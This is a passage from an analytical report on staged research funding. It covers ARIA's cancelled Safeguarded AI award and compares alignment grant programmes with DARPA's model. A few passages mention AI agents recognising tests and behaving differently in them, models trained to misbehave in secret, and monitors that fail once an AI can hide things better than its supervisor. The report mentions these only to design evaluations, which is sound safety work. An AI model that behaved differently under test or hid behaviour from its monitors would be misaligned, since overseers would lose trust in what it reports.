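
ARIA listed 22 theory projects in the tooling area. By September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* marked at least seven of them as closed. It didn't record whether they had reached their planned end dates, so the list doesn't show whether ARIA ended any of them early.

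### Paying for plans before research

ARIA first outlined the phases of the machine learning area in its *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest*, which invited people to register interest in founding or joining the new organization. It then published two calls for proposals, both titled *Safeguarded AI*, in April 2025 for Phase 1 and in June for Phase 2.

Phase 1 offered £1 million in all to at most five teams. Each would have the equivalent of one or two full-time staff for three and a half months to write a full proposal. One winner would then receive £18 million to do all the research from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. ARIA said it split the work to let more teams prepare a thorough bid and to reduce the risk of the large award.

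Teams without Phase 1 money could still compete for Phase 2. Those that missed the first deadline could send a shorter proposal until August 17. If ARIA liked a team's proposal, the team could discuss its ideas with the program's leaders, including its scientific director, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

Phase 1 did not pay for research. A full proposal could run to 50 pages, with up to 40 on the organization and at most ten on the technical plan. ARIA wanted to know about the board, legal structure, security arrangements and long-term funding because the AI tools could be dangerous in the wrong hands. For the same reason, it barred for-profit companies and universities from hosting the work directly, though they could set up a separate nonprofit to do so. Bidders also had to get other funders to promise at least £3.6 million, a fifth of ARIA's award, if the bid won.

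DARPA also pays for plans in Stage A of its quantum program, but uses them to judge a technology. ARIA's Phase 1 was better suited to finding out who could run a trustworthy organization. It could reveal a weak technical plan but would produce no experimental results.

ARIA told bidders that it had a high bar for the award and might fund nobody if it lacked confidence in all of them.

### Why ARIA stopped

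Phase 2 bids were due on October 1, 2025. Dalrymple described the cancellation in an interview that November, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Dalrymple told Ammann, then the program's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer that the selection would more likely than not end with no winner. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realized that ARIA could abandon the process so close to the deadline, but quickly agreed. They called the chief executive at the time, who approved. It is unclear from the interview whether this happened shortly before or after the deadline.

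The reason was the speed of progress in general-purpose AI. Over the previous year, four or five leading new models in a row had been more capable than Dalrymple expected. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, showed the same. Many of the capabilities that ARIA had planned to pay a special team to develop now looked likely to arrive soon anyway.

The worked example has so far covered only the chance that an idea would work, but ARIA's decision depended on whether its money would make a difference. In the example, a program that followed a good seedling cost $30 million and returned $50 million on average. Now suppose there is also a 40% chance that somebody else will produce the same result just as soon. The funder's money then matters only 60% of the time, so its average benefit falls to $30 million, which only equals the cost. Dalrymple seems to have thought the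 chance was well above 40% for many of the capabilities, in which case even an excellent bid might not have been worth funding.

ARIA had partly anticipated this. Its calls asked bidders to measure how well off-the-shelf tools did the work and to predict how much general AI progress would improve them, assuming no slowdown. The bids would have contained several outside estimates of what the award could add. If ARIA stopped before reading the bids, it saved reviewers' time but missed the best evidence it had asked for.

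### Where the £18 million went

According to Ammann, ARIA moved the £18 million to the tooling area to widen its scope and speed it up. The tools had been meant mainly for proving that systems such as power grids were safely controlled. Now they would also serve software, computer hardware and groups of AI agents working together. ARIA plans to release them openly. Dalrymple hopes AI companies will train their models on the tools, which would make the tools more useful.

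A few months later, ARIA dropped the planned second call in the applications area, and new money would go to cybersecurity instead, according to its program page, *Safeguarded AI*. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) had reported nine teams in the area's first phase. ARIA let the existing projects run to their scheduled end and considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress. One team, from the startup HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how drugs reach patients.

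ARIA gave another reason for this second change. A gatekeeper reduces the risks from dangerous AI only if people can't easily use the same AI without one. ARIA had supposed that companies might not make high-risk models openly available, and it concluded that events had proved this wrong. Ammann adds that governments had become less likely to agree soon on using gatekeepers. Neither problem depended on how well the research was going, so even an accurate test at the end of Phase 1 would not have detected them.

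Dalrymple later became the program's technical adviser, and Ammann took over as director. Ammann had helped to run the program since before it began, so, as in DARPA's quantum program, the successor already knew the work. ARIA said the handover did not change the tooling teams' contracts, funding or objectives.

### Eight-week sprints

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call published in May, is structured very differently from the cancelled competition. ARIA planned to fund three to six "Blue Teams", at about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, to build important security software with proofs that it resists certain kinds of attack. Examples include the software administrators use to log in to servers remotely, and a system that confines an AI agent to the tools and files it has permission to use. A separate Red Team, costing £2 million to £3 million, would try to break what the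 Blue Teams built.

The work runs in eight-week cycles, which ARIA calls sprints. A Blue Team spends six weeks building a component and proving it secure, while the Red Team watches. The Red Team then attacks it for a week and writes a report. In the last week, the Blue Team studies the report and agrees with ARIA on its next target. Projects that started on September 1, 2026, and end in November 2027 have time for seven or eight sprints.

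ARIA designed the sprints to keep the targets in step with what AI can do, because the targets in the machine learning area had not kept up. If AI models suddenly get much better at writing proofs, ARIA can set harder targets within eight weeks. The teams can also spend more on computing as AI becomes more useful. ARIA expects them to budget up to £200,000 a sprint for computing, or up to £1.4 million over seven sprints, which is roughly half of a grant.

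DARPA's critics in 2005 complained about reviews every 12 to 18 months, and ARIA's are far more frequent. Frequent reviews suit this work better because a computer can check a proof at once, and the Red Team can look for attacks that the proof did not cover. The review in the final week also threatens a team less than a go/no-go decision would, because ARIA describes it as a time to choose new targets rather than to drop teams. A team might still pick components it is sure it can finish in six weeks. ARIA tries to prevent this by approving each target and favoring teams whose early targets lead to more ambitious ones.

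One week of attacks on each system is a limited test, since a real attacker could spend months. The Red Team's access during the building phase partly makes up for this. Independent testing would take 10% to 15% of the £20 million.

ARIA planned to go from call to first sprint in 104 days, and it asked Blue Teams for five pages instead of 50. Teams also lose less on a shorter bid if ARIA changes its plans again. By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, more than it had planned. At the prices in the call, eight Blue Teams would cost £20 million to £28 million, at least the whole budget, so ARIA has probably made some awards smaller or added money.

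ARIA nevertheless kept the call open to more Blue Teams, with quarterly batches. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives October 31, 2026 as the first cut-off and November 30 as the decision date. ARIA may make no awards in a given quarter, and it may pause or close the call early. By December, it had not set dates for the next batch. A team in that batch might not start until spring 2027, which would leave it less time than ARIA's ten-month minimum for projects unless the agency moved the end date.

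### What stopping cost

ARIA's direct cost was at most £1 million for Phase 1, plus staff time. The £1 million is under 6% of the £18 million award, well below the worked example's limit of about a fifth. But this comparison makes Phase 1 look slightly better than it was, because Dalrymple's decision did not depend on the teams' findings, and ARIA could have learned about AI progress without paying them.

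Phase 1 was still useful because it postponed the commitment. If ARIA had chosen a winner without a planning phase and started the £18 million award in July 2025, it would have spent about £2.3 million by October, assuming an even £9 million a year. It would also have had to close or redirect a new organization that had just hired its staff. ARIA avoided that by keeping the two phases in separate awards, unlike DARPA in its last spaceplane agreement with Boeing.

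The teams lost more than ARIA's accounts show. ARIA paid each funded team for the work on its plan, which took up to seven person-months. A team without Phase 1 money had to write the same 30 to 50 pages at its own expense, find funders willing to promise £3.6 million and, ideally, get written promises from the people it hoped to hire. ARIA has not said how many unfunded teams there were. If ten had each spent three person-months, their unpaid work would total 30 person-months, about as much as ARIA bought from five funded teams.

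ARIA warned bidders that it might fund nobody if their plans weren't good enough, but not that it might decide it no longer wanted the work. The warning therefore makes the cancellation only somewhat fairer. Some teams may be warier of ARIA's next call.

An earlier decision would have saved applicants most of their effort. The evidence had built up over a year, so ARIA could have asked in June 2025, before it opened the second call, whether the award was still worthwhile. Instead, the question came up in a conversation a few months later. A funder in a fast-moving field could schedule this question before each call, when stopping would waste the least effort for applicants.

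ARIA had reserved the right to share governance ideas among the applicants, and it let them publish their answers. If ARIA or the teams released them, anyone who wants to found a secure nonprofit for AI research could still learn from several detailed designs.

Cancelling the machine learning area also left the program's tooling software without its planned maintainer. The winner was supposed to approve the software's requirements in May 2026 and take over its maintenance in 2027. Ammann now lists the maintenance and governance of the open-source tools among the program's unsolved problems.

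### Whether the new direction is better

No result yet shows that ARIA's new plan is better than its old one. The first cybersecurity sprint was due to end in late October 2026, and the first major milestone comes after three sprints, in early 2027. Even strong results would not show which plan was better, because nobody received the £18 million and we can't know what the cancelled organization would have achieved.

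The forecast behind the decision is better supported. Ammann cites a 2025 test of more than 12,000 software specifications, in which general-purpose models wrote code with a valid proof for 82% of tasks in one programming language, 44% in a second and 27% in a third. In 2026 a team used AI with no special training in proofs to rewrite a widely used compression program and prove that decompressing a file always returns the original data. ARIA would probably have wasted money by paying a separate team to teach models this skill.

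But these examples involve software, which has exact rules. The cancelled area also had to help experts write trustworthy models of power grids and hospitals, where the rules are uncertain and the data are messy. Rapid progress on software proofs is weaker evidence that this problem will be solved without the program's help. By moving both the machine learning money and the applications area away from such systems, ARIA delayed testing the program's boldest claim, that AI with proven safety can compete economically in the physical world. Ammann plans to return to these systems as the tools improve, but the program has only a year left.

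The forecast also covers only part of what ARIA had wanted to fund. Bidders could devote up to four-fifths of their proposals to how a nonprofit would keep powerful AI tools secure and use them for the public's benefit. AI companies may well develop the tools, but that would not create the nonprofit. In his account, Dalrymple explains why the technical work had become less valuable but does not discuss the loss of the nonprofit.

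Safeguarded AI is less connected to alignment than it was in 2024. Proofs that confine an AI agent to its permitted tools would limit what a misbehaving system could do, and better-protected software would help against AI-assisted hackers. But much of the new work is cybersecurity that would be worth doing even if AI systems always did what people intended. A funder can respond sensibly to events each time it changes a program and still end up far from its original problem. To guard against this, it could write down, before each change, which of its original questions it will stop trying to answer.

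### Could another funder have done this?

ARIA made the decision in one conversation and one call. A funder that relies on review panels would have found this harder, because reviewers usually judge which proposals are best, or whether any is good enough. They might well have picked a strong team for work that had lost much of its value. Someone has to be responsible for asking whether to continue the competition at all.

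Dalrymple had the authority to stop the program but did not think of doing so until a colleague, the technology officer, suggested it. It helped that the technology officer was outside the program and willing to ask an awkward question. A foundation with no program directors could copy this by asking someone who did not design a grant competition to argue for cancelling it.

Other funders would find it harder to copy the way ARIA moved the money. The £18 million stayed in Dalrymple's program, where tooling teams were already at work, so ending one area strengthened another. A program manager whose agency takes back unspent money, as the Pentagon's comptrollers did in 2007, has much less reason to suggest ending work early. A grant-maker that approves each grant separately could cancel a competition but might need months to approve a new use for the money. It could shorten the delay by agreeing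 in advance where the money would go if it made no award.

Four people at ARIA quickly redirected nearly a third of a £59 million program based on a forecast, and Dalrymple's account mentions no outside review. The forecast has held up well so far, but the same process would have let them drop a sound project because of a passing enthusiasm. A funder could reduce this risk and still move almost as quickly by giving two independent experts a week to challenge the decision, and by publishing the forecast so that others could later check it.

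## Alignment grant-makers: what they stage now and what copying DARPA would take

ARIA had a second stage, which it cancelled, but most other large funders of alignment research seem to have none. They make one award per project, and a team that does well has to enter a new competition, if there is one, to get more funding.

### Britain's seed grants

The closest thing to a DARPA seedling came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI and funds research on its risks. Its Systemic Safety Grants paid for work on protecting hospitals, financial markets and other systems that increasingly depend on AI, which is related to alignment research but distinct from it. According to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, a first phase worth £4 million would support about 20 projects with up to £200,000 each, and the rest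 of the £8.5 million fund would follow in later phases. C2D3's *AI Safety Institute*, a notice from a University of Cambridge data science center, describes the awards as 12-month seed grants, with "more substantial awards" planned for future rounds.

The first phase went ahead, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 winners. In September 2025 the institute had all 20 projects under way but listed no further round, so the second phase may not have happened. The remaining £4.5 million could have given four or five of the 20 teams about £1 million each. In March 2025 the institute had instead opened a separate £5 million Challenge Fund. The UK government again capped awards at £200,000, so a seed team could use the fund to get another small grant but not the larger one.

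The institute's Alignment Project, launched in July 2025 with a group of governments, companies and charities, is bigger. More than 800 applicants from 42 countries sent proposals, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101, helped them improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60 in February 2026 from a pot of £27 million. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged £450,000. The project selected proposals in stages, which is cheap, but did not stage the funding.

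The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* had promised another round for the summer of 2026. By August, it had closed applications and described a similar program in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expected to run other academic grants. Even if the round had opened, it would have been a new competition rather than a second stage for the first 60 teams. The institute does not appear to have reported stopping a project under any of these schemes. That means little so far for the Alignment Project, since most of its work is less than a year old.

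### OpenAI, Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences

Private funders have published even less about second stages. In December 2023, OpenAI offered $10 million in Superalignment Fast Grants, with awards of $100,000 to $2 million for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. It dissolved the team behind the grants in May 2024. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, set aside about $40 million for technical AI safety research in early 2025 and asked applicants for a short expression of interest before a full proposal. The same year, Schmidt Sciences, a charity co-founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, gave about $10 million to 27 safety projects, an average of about $370,000 each.

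None of the three appears to have published a rule for moving a project from a small award to a larger one, or a list of projects it ended early. Coefficient Giving's public grant list includes organizations it has funded several times. A repeat grant can serve the same purpose as an option, but only the funder knows whether the first grant's results decided the second.

OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences also give money through the Alignment Project. OpenAI's share is £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

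### From the AI Action Plan to AI Forge

DARPA itself now has an alignment-related program. In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which recommended that DARPA lead work "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness." Interpretability means explaining why an AI system behaves as it does, control means keeping it within the limits its operators set, and adversarial robustness means withstanding deliberate attack.

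AI Forge followed. DARPA runs it with the National Science Foundation and the government's AI standards center. In January 2026, DARPA held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. DARPA's resulting report, *AI Forge* (2026), sets research challenges under the plan's three headings. One is to develop AI models that recognize the limits of their competence and stop to ask a person for guidance when the stakes are high. Another is to develop secure enclosures for AI agents that may not be trustworthy.

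In June, DARPA asked universities to describe what they could contribute. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* shared the request on LessWrong, an online forum popular with alignment researchers. DARPA's *AI Forge* reports nearly 130 responses. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, handles the contracts. Each cycle, a university may submit one five-page abstract, a governing council invites some teams to a pitch day, and the winners get 12 months of funding, according to *AI Forge*. In the first cycle, a project could receive up to $1.5 million, plus computing time and credits for using AI companies' models. Lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents. Similar restrictions drove some computer scientists away from DARPA in the early 2000s.

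The published process ends with each team demonstrating its results to the council at the end of the 12 months. It includes no option or larger second award, although DARPA hopes that AI companies will invest in lines of research that look promising. Teams can also enter later cycles, which should open about every six months.

By late November 2026, 16 months after the Action Plan, AI Forge had posted a second set of challenges in *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* but had announced no awards. DARPA had cut the challenges from 15 to nine, and had added a heading on how to justify trusting an AI system and a challenge on controlling AI systems that do research on their own. These changes were sensible, but AI Forge made them before publicly reporting an answer to any of the first set.

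| Scheme | First award | What the funder said would follow | What had followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | Up to £200,000 for 12 months | Larger awards in later phases | No second phase listed by September 2025 |
| Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million | A new round in summer 2026 | No round by August 2026, and none likely that year |
| AI Forge | Up to $1.5 million for 12 months | New calls about every six months | Second set of challenges, no awards announced by late November 2026 |

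### The case for copying DARPA

DARPA argues that its challenges "lack immediate commercial payoff" and that companies therefore neglect them. Matthew Marge, its program manager for AI Forge, says in DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) that the work needs both the companies' scale and the universities' depth, which makes it "difficult to pursue in either environment alone." DARPA wants to "de-risk" the challenges so that companies will take them on. This follows the logic of a real option, except that DARPA expects someone else to fund the second stage.

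When it announced the 60 projects, the UK institute wrote, "Methods that work for today's models may not hold up tomorrow." This is a reason to decide on funding in steps. A funder that commits money to one method for three years, rather than six months, is betting that the method will still work after several generations of models.

These are the views of officials promoting their own programs. Azoulay and colleagues offer a more detached test, with three conditions for using the ARPA model. The research needs a clear mission with measurable goals. The technology should exist but be relatively unexplored, with a lot of room for improvement. And something should be stopping private companies from developing it on their own.

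Alignment research meets the second condition best. Azoulay and colleagues describe a technology's progress as an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then steep, then flat. They say the ARPA model fits technologies near the bottom of the curve, where a method works in a laboratory but few people have put effort into it. Interpretability and control seem to be about there. A purely mathematical theory of what it means for an AI system to have a goal may come before the curve begins, and refining the training methods that companies already use comes too late for the ARPA model.

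The third condition holds only in part. A company has good reason to make its chatbot follow instructions, because customers want that, but less reason to pay for tests that might show its next model to be unsafe or for methods that would mostly help its competitors. ARIA misjudged what companies would do without its funding when it planned, in Safeguarded AI, to pay for tools that AI companies were about to produce anyway. The first condition, measurable goals, is the most doubtful of the three and also one of the practical obstacles.

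### Six obstacles

#### Finding program managers

Azoulay and colleagues warn that the model cannot work with underqualified staff, because it depends on their judgment. An alignment funder would need people who know the field well enough to overrule reviewers and who will give up research for three years. Designing a program can take up to half of an ARPA-E director's three-year term. Experienced managers also have other offers. Adam Russell, for example, had worked at DARPA, IARPA and the health agency ARPA-H before running the National Science Foundation's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative, according to Ruiz (2026), in *A New Model for Science Funding*.

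The field would not need many program managers, though. ARPA-E had about 15 program directors for a budget of about $280 million a year, or roughly $19 million each. At that ratio, two people could run the first round of the Alignment Project. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff, some of whom already advise its grant holders. It could appoint a few of them for a term as program managers with the power to stop projects.

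Independent managers may be harder to find than expert ones. In a small field, a manager will know most of the applicants and may hope to work for one of them next. Azoulay and colleagues also point out that a program can fail without hurting its manager's next career move. Written reasons for each decision and a second opinion from someone with no stake in the field would help with both problems, but would take an extra week or two.

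#### Getting money back

A foundation that pays a whole grant upfront can't easily recover the money if the work goes badly. The UK institute's Challenge Fund avoided this problem by paying after it approved a final report, or sometimes after each milestone. This protects the funder, but the research team has to cover salaries in the meantime, which is usually possible for a university but not for a three-person nonprofit. The rule therefore favors institutions with cash reserves.

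DARPA's base period and option is a better solution, because a funder that has not yet paid for the second stage has no money to recover. The funder should reserve the second-stage money when it makes the first awards. The Systemic Safety Grants announcement included a second phase, but that was apparently not enough to make it happen.

#### Too few rivals

Down-selection needs several teams working on the same problem, and the Alignment Project's 60 projects mostly address different ones. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying what rules and incentives should surround AI systems. Two Stanford researchers are testing a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict. A funder could not sensibly choose between these two projects at a gate, and if either failed, nobody else would be doing the same work.

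This is partly a result of the funder's choices. With more than 800 applications, the institute could have picked five narrow problems and funded several teams on each. AI Forge is closer to that design. If all 129 universities in its forum had each sent one abstract in the first cycle, its 15 challenges would have drawn an average of eight or nine each. However, the Air Force's small business awards did better when companies could propose anything than when calls were narrow. A funder could therefore keep one open call for surprising ideas and judge those against fixed criteria, as DARPA judges its quantum companies.

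#### Scoring the results

IARPA could rank its forecasters because the outcomes were known within a year, but nobody can check that soon whether a method will keep a future, more capable AI system honest. Azoulay and colleagues' doubts about the BRAIN Initiative apply to alignment as a whole, for the same reason.

Parts of the problem are easier to score. Suppose a team claims its tool can detect hidden behavior in an AI model. A separate group can train some models to misbehave in secret, leave others alone, and ask the team to say which are which. The test costs little to run and can be repeated, and the team can't tune its tool to the answers if it never sees them. DARPA takes a similar approach with the withheld flight data in CyPhER Forge. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, DARPA's CLARA program ties some payments to demonstrations and to competitive hackathons, which put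 different methods through the same exercise.

Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it. Planted misbehavior may be easier to find than misbehavior that arises by accident, and according to DARPA's challenge report, capable AI agents can learn to recognize a test and behave differently in it. But a tool that can't find planted faults is unlikely to find natural ones. A funder could therefore reasonably stop work on a tool that fails, but a pass is a poor basis for declaring the problem solved. Theoretical projects have no equivalent test, so a longer grant with lenient reviews, like the Howard Hughes appointments, is probably better for them than a gate.

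#### Keeping staff between grants

A small research group that runs out of money for four months may break up as its members take other jobs. The Challenge Fund's published timetable allowed up to 12 weeks to assess a first application, four to six weeks to write a full one, up to 12 weeks to decide and up to four weeks to start after signing, or up to 34 weeks in all. To be sure of avoiding a gap in funding, a team on a 12-month grant would have to apply by about week 18, when it was a third of the way through the work and might have no results.

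The remedy is to decide on further funding before the first stage ends and to pay a small amount of bridge money while the decision is pending. DARPA starts negotiating the next stage of its quantum program early for the same reason. Bridge money also gives teams that fail time to write up what went wrong, which they have little reason to do once their funding stops. It is hard to justify to an auditor, though, because some of it goes to projects the funder has decided to end.

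#### Access to models and computing power

Much alignment research requires access to the most capable AI systems, which belong to a few companies. A company can end a project without a gate decision by withdrawing access, as Boeing's departure ended the spaceplane program. It can also limit what the researchers publish. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers.

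METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. A funder could require a similar clause in every grant that uses a company's private systems, and could get the company's written agreement to second-stage access before paying for the first stage. AI Forge and the Alignment Project both supply computing time or credits, which removes one cost. Researchers can also work on models that developers have released for anyone to run, though findings about those may not carry over to the strongest systems.

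OpenAI provides about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, and Anthropic and Microsoft are also in the coalition. Their support is welcome, but they should have no vote on whether to continue a project that has found something wrong with one of their models.

### Gates or managers?

The history that Azoulay and colleagues tell suggests that go/no-go reviews may not be the most important part of DARPA for a grant-maker that can't copy everything. In the 1960s and 1990s DARPA published broad calls and focused on funding the right people. It stressed milestones and go/no-go reviews mainly under Heilmeier in the 1970s and Tether in the 2000s. Program managers had wide discretion throughout. One of them, Robert Taylor, gave the contract for the internet's predecessor to an assembled team instead of the large contractor Raytheon, because he thought the team was a better cultural fit. The stricter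 approach also had a famous success, since stealth aircraft came out of the 1970s, and nobody has measured the difference in results between the two styles.

Small business awards come closest to the opposite case, since they have stages but much less discretion. The Energy Department's first awards worked well even though officials' rankings barely predicted which companies would succeed. At ARPA-E, a director had to recommend stopping, while at ARIA, stopping took one conversation among people with the authority to act, before any bid had won. Most likely, small first awards can do good without a strong manager if someone is waiting to pay for the next step, but stopping depends on a particular person who can and will do it.

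If Azoulay and colleagues are right that the parts of the ARPA model work best together, gates and managers would each work less well alone. They recommend that agencies experiment with the length of managers' terms, the frequency of reviews and the duration of projects. Alignment funders could also experiment by randomly assigning each project either to a manager who can stop it or to a fixed rule for stopping it. One funder with 20 projects would detect only a very large difference between the two, so several funders would have to pool their results.

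### Ten months in a fast-moving field

Staging takes time, and AI is changing quickly. METR measures this change with a "time horizon". A model's 50% horizon is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that the model should complete half the time (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). It describes how hard the task is, not how long the AI system works on it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

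If task length doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) over *t* months. The next table shows this growth for a six-month seedling with different contracting times.

| Route | Months until the result | Growth in task length by then |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month seedling with no contracting delay | 6.0 | 3× |
| Eight weeks to award, as DARPA planned for Seedling Week | 7.8 | 5× |
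| 120 days to award, as in Disruptioneering | 9.9 | 7× |
| 34 weeks to award, the Challenge Fund's longest timetable | 13.8 | 14× |
| 120 days to award, then six months to launch a program | 15.9 | 22× |

On the third route, a seedling might be designed around models that can handle a 27-hour task, about the best METR found among public models in November. By the time it produced results, models would be able to handle a task of about 180 hours, or more than a month of full-time work. Some alignment results would be out of date by then, probably including a monitoring method that relies on the AI system being worse than its supervisor at hiding things.

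The funder's choice depends on how fast the result loses value, which need not match METR's curve. In the worked example, the staged plan broke even when delay cut the value of success from $100 million to $63 million. If a seedling and its contract add ten months, the plan breaks even when a result's value halves every 15 months, and staging is worthwhile if the value lasts longer. If the value halved every 3.6 months, in step with the growth in task length, the delay would destroy about 85% of it.

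METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check most of the answers. AI progress is slower to show in work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Seedlings that study what to test and what would count as evidence that a system is safe should therefore stay useful longer than seedlings that build a tool an AI model could soon write by itself.

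DARPA has shown that it can cut the contracting delay almost to nothing. At a pitch day on AI and biology, it heard 77 teams and signed same-day agreements with 42 of them, for awards of $100,000, $200,000 or $300,000. The teams had first sent in short papers, so the whole process took longer than a day. But faster contracting doesn't shorten the research itself, which still accounts for most of the delay. To shorten that, a funder could ask for a smaller result in four months, on the assumption that teams with capable AI assistants will work faster.

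### An illustration with £10 million

This invented design shows how the parts could fit together. A funder has £10 million and picks a problem where it can score results, such as finding hidden behavior in AI models.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 20 seedlings of £150,000, lasting four months | £3.0 million |
| Independent tests at the gate | £0.6 million |
| Bridge money of £40,000 for each of the 20 teams | £0.8 million |
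| Six second-stage awards of £900,000, lasting 12 months | £5.4 million |
| Publishing results, including failures | £0.2 million |
| Total | £10.0 million |

The funder allows eight weeks from the call to the awards. At the end of the seedlings, a separate group gives each team 30 models, having planted a hidden behavior in 15 of them. To pass, a team must identify at least 12 of the 15 and wrongly flag no more than three of the others. A team guessing by coin toss would pass about three times in 10,000. The tests, the decision and the second contract take a month, and the bridge money roughly covers each team's costs for that month.

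The funder publishes the stopping rule with the call. A team stops if it fails the test, or if a general-purpose AI model, with a day's effort from the testers, does as well as the team's tool. In the second case, the funder would be paying for something it could soon get for free. The program manager may keep funding one failing team per round but has to publish the reason. If 14 teams fail, keeping one lets through 7% of the bad results, far below the 36% at which the funder in the worked example began to lose money.

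Halfway through the second stage, the manager and the teams reset the targets. If METR's trend holds, AI systems will by then be able to do tasks about 12 times as long as when the call opened. If fewer than six teams pass the gate, the money for each unused award pays for four more seedlings, including their tests and bridge money, so the manager can stop a project without losing the budget.

Whether this beats making larger awards depends on how accurate the test is. Suppose, as in the worked example, that one idea in five is sound and the test is right 80% of the time. About six of the 20 teams pass, and the funder backs about three sound ideas for a full year. If it had spent the £10 million on £900,000 awards without seedlings, it could have made 11 and backed about two sound ideas. If the test is right only 60% of the time, the staged plan backs fewer than two. The two plans back about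 the same number when the test is right about 70% of the time. A funder could estimate the test's accuracy before the first call by running it on a few methods that researchers already know to work or to fail. If the accuracy fell short of 70%, the funder should spend the money on larger awards.
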